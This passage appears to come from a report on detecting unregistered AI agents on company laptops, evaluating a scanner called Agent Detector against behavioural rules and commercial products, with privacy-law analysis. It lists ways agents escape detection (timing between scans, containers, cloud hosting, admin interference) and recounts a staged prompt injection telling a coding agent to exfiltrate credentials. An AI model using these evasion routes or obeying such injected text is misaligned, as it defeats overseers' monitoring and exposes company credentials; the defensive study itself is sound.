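Flagging every program that keeps a connection to an outside service while running commands would catch agents, but also programmers' ordinary tools, which do this all day. For example, the command `npm install`, which downloads packages of code, holds an encrypted connection open and starts a shell to run the packages' installation scripts.

Canale and Soulis give their point about behavioural twins a precise form. They describe a running program p by two sets of features:

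x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

Here β is its behaviour, such as the processes it starts and the number and timing of its connections, and ι is identity, meaning anything that names the program or the service it contacts. Take an agent a that calls a model every five seconds and passes commands to a shell. Now change only the address, so that the same script calls a public index of Python packages. The result, b, is an ordinary piece of automation and the agent's twin, because β(a) = β(b) while ι(a) ≠ ι(b). A rule f that uses only behaviour must give both the same answer:

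f(a) = f(b)

Programs a and b have the same values on everything the rule measures, so whatever its thresholds, the rule either flags both and raises a false alarm about b, or flags neither and misses a.

The argument is sound but limited, because a real agent and a real automation script rarely behave identically. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a better behavioural rule might use the stream of small pieces in which a model sends its answer, or the short gap between the end of an answer and the agent's next command. One study they cite identified agents from the size and timing of encrypted network traffic, with an F1 score of 0.866. That method needs a recording point on the network and trained models, and it does not identify the process or the user. The tests described below include only two simple rules, so they do not show how well such a method would work on an endpoint.

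A connection to a model provider shows that a program uses a model, but not that it is an agent, since chat programs make the same connection. Canale and Soulis therefore look for a process that both contacts a model provider and acts on the computer.

### How the detector works

The detector relies on a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 entries for services where agents reach models. One scan goes through these steps:

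1. A scheduled task starts the scan two minutes after somebody logs on and then every hour. It runs under SYSTEM, a Windows account with very broad rights, so that it can inspect every user's processes.
2. The program reads the running processes, open connections, installed software, configuration files and execution history. It sends nothing over the network.
3. It examines more closely any process that matches the catalogue, is connected to a listed service or is waiting for connections on a port that local models commonly use.
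4. It tries to link each connection to a model service, leaving browsers out because the company's web controls already cover them.
5. If a process that uses a model has started a shell or a script interpreter, directly or through one other process, the program labels it a probable agent.
6. It groups the evidence into one finding per tool and user, rates its confidence, and checks whether the organisation has approved the tool.
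7. It writes a report and, if an unapproved tool is there, shows the user a notice.

The fourth step is the least reliable, because Windows lists a connection's numerical address but not the name of the service. The address is enough to identify providers, such as Anthropic, that publish a range of addresses reserved for their own service. Other providers share addresses with unrelated websites through a content-delivery network, a set of servers that many sites rent. For these, the detector checks the DNS cache, where Windows stores the addresses of names that programs have looked up for a few minutes after the lookup. The detector gives a match there low confidence unless the process has also started a shell.

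A scan took about 0.15 seconds. Run every hour for a day, it would use less than ten seconds of processor time.

The detector gives whoever maintains the register a tool, a user and a computer, with the evidence for each, but not the agent's purpose. It records that a setting for a model provider's key exists, but never the key itself, and it does not list the databases an agent contacts. It would therefore have found the developer's coding agent but not shown that the agent had borrowed the report's service account.

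### The experiment

Canale and Soulis tested the detector on one Windows laptop with 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components that are not agents, and 9 harmless workloads. The agents were scripts that contacted a real service every few seconds with an invalid key, so no model answered, and most of them sent a harmless command to a shell each time. The 3 AI components were a process that loaded a module with a name like that of software for running models, an MCP server on its own, and a program that called a model provider but had no tools.

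Of the nine harmless workloads, three behaved almost identically to agents in the test, and five were ordinary programming jobs such as downloading packages. The ninth ran a version-control program in a loop and had a setting meant for a model service, which had misled an earlier version of the detector.

Each test lasted about half a minute and included three scans. Canale and Soulis ran the full set of tests five times with a standard user's rights and five times with an administrator's. They compared Agent Detector with a search for known file names and with two behavioural rules. One rule flagged any script interpreter that had an encrypted web connection and had started a shell, and the other flagged any program that met both conditions. In the table, a program counts as flagged if the method flagged it in most of the five runs. Precision is the share of flagged programs that were agents,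 and recall is the share of agents that the method flagged. The 95% intervals are in brackets.

| Method | Agents found (of 12) | Harmless workloads flagged (of 9) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known file names | 0 | 0 | None flagged | 0.00 (0.00–0.26) |
| Behavioural rule, interpreters only | 9 | 4 | 0.69 (0.39–0.91) | 0.75 (0.43–0.95) |
| Behavioural rule, any program | 10 | 4 | 0.71 (0.42–0.92) | 0.83 (0.52–0.98) |
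| Agent Detector, standard user | 12 | 0 | 1.00 (0.74–1.00) | 1.00 (0.74–1.00) |
| Agent Detector, administrator | 11 | 0 | 1.00 (0.72–1.00) | 0.92 (0.62–1.00) |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and `npm install`. They also missed an agent that used a local model and one that operated a browser instead of a shell. On the laptop's real software, the broader rule correctly flagged Claude Code but also flagged a code editor and the Windows desktop.

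The administrator's scans found one fewer agent, but the extra rights did not cause the miss. The missed agent connected only intermittently, and the scans happened to run between its connections.

### Why a perfect score means less than it seems

Earlier versions of the detector had failed some of these tests, and its makers corrected it in response. The first version flagged the version-control loop as an agent. The next missed all four agents whose providers were behind a CDN, because it looked up DNS cache entries in the wrong form. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that five of the 21 tests behind the precision and recall figures helped to shape the version that passed them, and they no longer treat those five as fair tests.

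They first attributed the second failure to missing administrator rights, which the detector's own report listed as the cause. They found the real fault only when a scan with those rights had the same gap. A company could easily make this mistake with any scanner that reports causes for its own failures.

The test conditions also favoured the detector. The evidence of all but one of the agents stayed visible throughout the test, and the scans began seconds after each agent started, when its provider's name was normally still in the cache. Even so, the detector found the OpenAI agent in only three of the five standard runs, because OpenAI's cache entries last at most a minute.

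The evaluation is also generous about what counts as finding an agent. For the browser-driving agent and the intermittent one, the detector found only that a program was using a model. It reported the same about the component without tools, which was not an agent. Canale and Soulis leave the three components out of the precision figure because a company may well want to know about them. But the detector flagged all three, and if they counted as false alarms in a search for agents, its precision would be 12 out of 15, or 0.80. The precision of the behavioural rules would also fall slightly, to 0.64 and 0.67.

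With so few tests, the intervals for all the methods except the file-name search overlap. A method that raised no false alarms on the nine harmless workloads could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as one in three, even if those workloads were a random sample of office software. They were not, and the experimenters chose how many twins to include among them, so the precision of the behavioural rules partly reflects that choice. The experiment is much better evidence about which kinds of program each method confuses than about how often a company would see errors.

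Canale and Soulis separately compared the detector with an inventory script, using the real tools on the same laptop. The two agreed on all nine tools checked, three of which were active. The script reads the same kinds of files as the detector, so both could miss the same things.

### How the timing of scans changes the result

Each hourly scan is a snapshot and may miss a working agent. To measure this, Canale and Soulis ran the intermittent agent for about seven minutes. It called its provider every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds after each call. They scanned at 40 random moments and found the agent in 15 of the scans, or 38% (95% interval 23% to 54%).

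If each scan has a 0.38 chance of finding an agent and the scans are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.38)⁵ ≈ 0.91

Using the ends of the interval instead of 0.38 gives a range of 73% to 98%. Repeating an unreliable scan can therefore work well, but the calculation assumes that the agent is active during all five scans. If an agent is active for only ten minutes a day, there is about a one-in-six chance that an hourly scan happens while it is active, and then a 0.38 chance that the scan finds it. The chance of finding it is therefore 6% a day, and the chance of finding it at least once in 20 working days is about 73%.

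Scans on a regular schedule may not be independent chances to find an agent. In the main experiment, the scans and the agent's calls came at nearly the same moments in every run. The detector found the intermittent agent when the third scan began less than about 26 seconds into the test and missed it when that scan began up to a second later. The five runs therefore gave little more information than one. The same could happen in a company that scans on the hour if an agent runs only from 30 to 35 minutes past each hour, because no scan would ever find it running. Starting each scan at a random minute within the hour would remove the problem with almost no extra work.

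Agents that keep one connection open are hard to find for a different reason. If the provider is behind a CDN, the detector can recognise the connection only while the provider's name is in the DNS cache, and the agent has no need to look it up again. Canale and Soulis ran one such agent for each of four providers, three times, and scanned every 15 seconds for six minutes. All the agents stayed connected, but only 168 of the 288 scans (58%) linked the connection to its provider, and none did so after 295 seconds.

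The test lasted only six minutes, so 58% is far too optimistic for an hourly scan. If such an agent stayed connected for an hour and nothing else looked up the provider's name, the detector could recognise it for at most the first five minutes. A scan at a random moment in that hour would then have at most a one-in-twelve chance of recognising the agent. For OpenAI, whose entries last no more than a minute, the chance would be at most one in sixty.

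Timing matters less for commercial products, since their installation records and history remain between sessions. An hourly scan is most likely to miss home-made agents, which are also unlikely to be in the company's register unless their builders declared them. A coverage estimate that uses such a scan as its second list will therefore tend to be too high.

### What the scan cannot find

The detector misses several kinds of agent, no matter how often it runs. Canale and Soulis measured three of the cases below and described the rest based on the design.

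| Kind of agent | Why the scan misses it | Where evidence may exist |
|---|---|---|
| Very short-lived scripts | They finish between scans | Continuous monitoring |
| Agents that use an unlisted intermediary | Nothing identifies the service as a model | Network records, invoices |
| Agents in virtual machines or containers | Their processes are not in the main system's list | Controls on the virtual machine |
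| Agents that run in the cloud | They leave nothing on the laptop | The hosting platform's own list |
| Agents on personal devices | The company does not manage the device | Grants and sign-in logs |
| Agents hidden by the computer's administrator | An administrator can interfere with the scan | A sudden lack of reports from that computer |

The catalogue also goes out of date as new agents appear and providers rename products and change addresses. During the project, Canale and Soulis found that a folder they had treated as a sign of one GitHub tool now belonged to another as well. They compare the upkeep to that of antivirus software. A company with nobody to do it should expect the detector to get steadily worse.

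### Continuous commercial monitoring

Security products that run all the time avoid the timing problem. Windows can log each new process, each connection and, with the right settings, each domain name a process looks up. A rule could then flag any process that looks up a model provider's domain and starts a shell, even if it runs for only five seconds. Canale and Soulis expect this to catch the short-lived scripts their detector misses, but they did not test it. The rule would miss anything that is installed or configured but not running, and a company would have to store and search much more data.

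Microsoft and CrowdStrike sell monitoring of this kind, and their products differ from Agent Detector in more than timing.

| | Agent Detector | Microsoft Defender | CrowdStrike Falcon Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it looks | Hourly | When a supported agent runs | Continuously |
| Home-made agents | Some, while they run | Not on the documented list | Claims to find unknown agents |
| Prompts | Does not read them | Inspects them if runtime protection is on | Records them for supported agents |
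| Response | Notice to the user | Inventory, with blocking of attacks on some agents | Can block unapproved types of agent |
| Published test | One small experiment | None in its documentation | None in its announcements |

Microsoft's documentation for the preview lists 23 supported agents, counting command-line and editor versions separately. Defender counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent, so Claude Code open in 15 project folders is a single entry. The developer and her two colleagues would therefore have three entries, which matches the number of configured agents only by coincidence. If the developer had set up a second copy with access to production, she would need two records in the register but would still have one entry in Defender.

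According to Microsoft's instructions, each inventory entry shows the process, the device, the user, the MCP servers and the date Defender first detected the agent. It also shows whether the agent is set to act without asking for approval, which would help a reviewer choose a risk tier. Discovery doesn't raise alerts by itself, but Shteinberg (2026) says in *The next frontier in endpoint security* that customers can write their own rules to raise them, for example when a new agent with risky settings appears on an administrator's device. A company could also use the inventory to find agents without a record and send their users a registration form.

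Shteinberg, writing for Microsoft, also describes a map of what each agent's user can reach, such as cloud storage and encryption keys. The map is a good start on effective permissions, but it is based on the access of the identities linked to the device, so it may not include a shared key stored in a configuration file.

CrowdStrike (2026) says Falcon Guardian, the product behind its count of 18,000 agents at one customer, finds "known and previously unknown" agents. It says the software also links a user's prompt to the tools the agent called and the changes that followed on the computer. When an agent uses a borrowed identity, this record could establish who or what acted. In a staged demonstration that Columbus describes, a web page contained a hidden instruction for a coding agent to load a malicious add-on and send out its credentials. The software blocked the attempt, and a search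 then found 12 agents that had used the same add-on.

CrowdStrike does not explain how its product recognises an agent that nobody has catalogued. In its press release, the company calls agents' behaviour "indistinguishable from legitimate user activity", which is close to the problem of the behavioural twin. If the product also identifies the model service, it may do better than the two simple rules, but it could then face the same difficulty with unlisted services. A buyer could test this in an afternoon by running a few home-made agents and their twins on a spare laptop.

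Buyers should also check which operating systems each feature covers. Shteinberg says Defender discovers agents on Windows and macOS, whereas the product documentation mentions only Windows. CrowdStrike's blog post includes Linux, but its press release of the same day does not.

### Telling staff or stopping the agent

When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent with enough confidence, it opens a window that lists the user's AI tools, marks each as approved or not, and links to the company's policy. The user must tick a box and click to accept. The detector then logs the user's identity, the tools and the version of the text. It shows the window again at the next scan if the agent is still there, but it never blocks anything.

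Canale and Soulis give several reasons for informing people instead of blocking their tools. Telling well-meaning employees what the policy allows and whom to ask is often the most effective control. Blocking the tools a company can see may push people towards personal devices, where it can't see them. Companies also already have other software that can block programs. The second reason is plausible, but they give no measurements to support it. They cite a study in which prohibition left almost as much risk as the baseline, but that result comes from a model with chosen parameters.

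A notice leaves the agent running. If an agent is sending customer records to a provider that the company has no contract with, the company may not want to wait for the agent's user to read a policy. It could reasonably block the few agents it judges too dangerous and show a notice for the others. Blocking also has limits. Microsoft describes a policy that blocks "common ways" of running one agent, OpenClaw, and can take up to eight hours to reach a company's computers. Blocking specific products also doesn't stop agents that run as unnamed scripts.

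False alarms are more disruptive when each one opens a window that someone must respond to. Suppose a company has 10,000 laptops, each scanned eight times a working day, and one scan in a thousand is wrong. There would be 80 false alarms a day, each requiring someone to acknowledge an agent they do not have. Canale and Soulis recommend a trial period without notices, in which the company measures the false alarms and completes its list of approved tools.

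Even a correct notice may lose its effect if it appears every hour. They chose that frequency for the tested version but did not settle which frequency is best. For a register, it would make sense to stop the notice once the user has registered the agent and somebody has begun the review.

The logged acknowledgement doesn't prove that the user accepted the text because, as Canale and Soulis point out, any program running under the user's account, including an agent, can write the same entry. The entry shows that the account accepted the text but not whether the user or an agent did, which is the same ambiguity that makes borrowed identities a problem.

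They also removed a sentence from the standard notice that made users responsible for whatever an agent did on their computer. French law, for example, limits an employee's liability to the employer, so the sentence could have been wrong. A company that asks people to accept ownership of an agent in its register should check its wording for the same error.

### Privacy and employment law

A program that inspects every employee's laptop is a monitoring tool, whatever it is looking for. Canale and Soulis interpret the law in the European Union and France, which they consider among the strictest. Rules differ in other countries, so companies there would need their own legal advice.

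Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an employer needs a legal basis for the monitoring, typically its legitimate interest in securing its systems. Public authorities need another basis for their official tasks. Consent is rarely a valid basis, because employees cannot freely refuse their employer. Clicking "accept" on the notice therefore shows only that an employee received the information. The employer must also collect no more than it needs, tell staff what it collects, and assess the effect on their privacy beforehand if the risk to them is likely to be high. Canale and Soulis advise companies to assume that hourly scans of every laptop require such an assessment.

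French law also bars employers from using a device to collect information about employees without telling them about it first. A company with at least 50 employees must inform and consult its works council before it introduces a way to monitor their activity. France's data protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive and expects employers to look for less intrusive methods first. These duties also apply during the trial period without notices, so the company can leave out the pop-up window but must still tell its staff about the scans.

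That is hard to reconcile with the usual design of commercial discovery tools. Canale and Soulis quote Microsoft's guidance that scans "run silently on managed devices" and that users "are not notified". An employer can still use a general announcement to meet its duty to inform people, but employees are not told when an agent is found, which is when they could register or remove it.

Even a detector that reads no prompts can show who works late and who relies on an agent most, because eight scans a day for 20 days produce 160 readings per person. A fleet report that lists only computers and tools can reveal the same habits, since a laptop usually belongs to one person. A register needs much less data. The company could keep the tool, the user, and the first and last dates, and delete the hourly readings once somebody has checked the record.

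Software that reads prompts goes considerably further. Microsoft's runtime protection inspects the user's prompts, the tool calls the agent is about to make and the responses it gets, to catch hidden malicious instructions. Those prompts may include an employee's questions about a colleague's illness or her own pay. Stopping an attack may justify inspecting such text, but keeping it just to complete a list of agents is much harder to justify, because the name of the tool would be enough.
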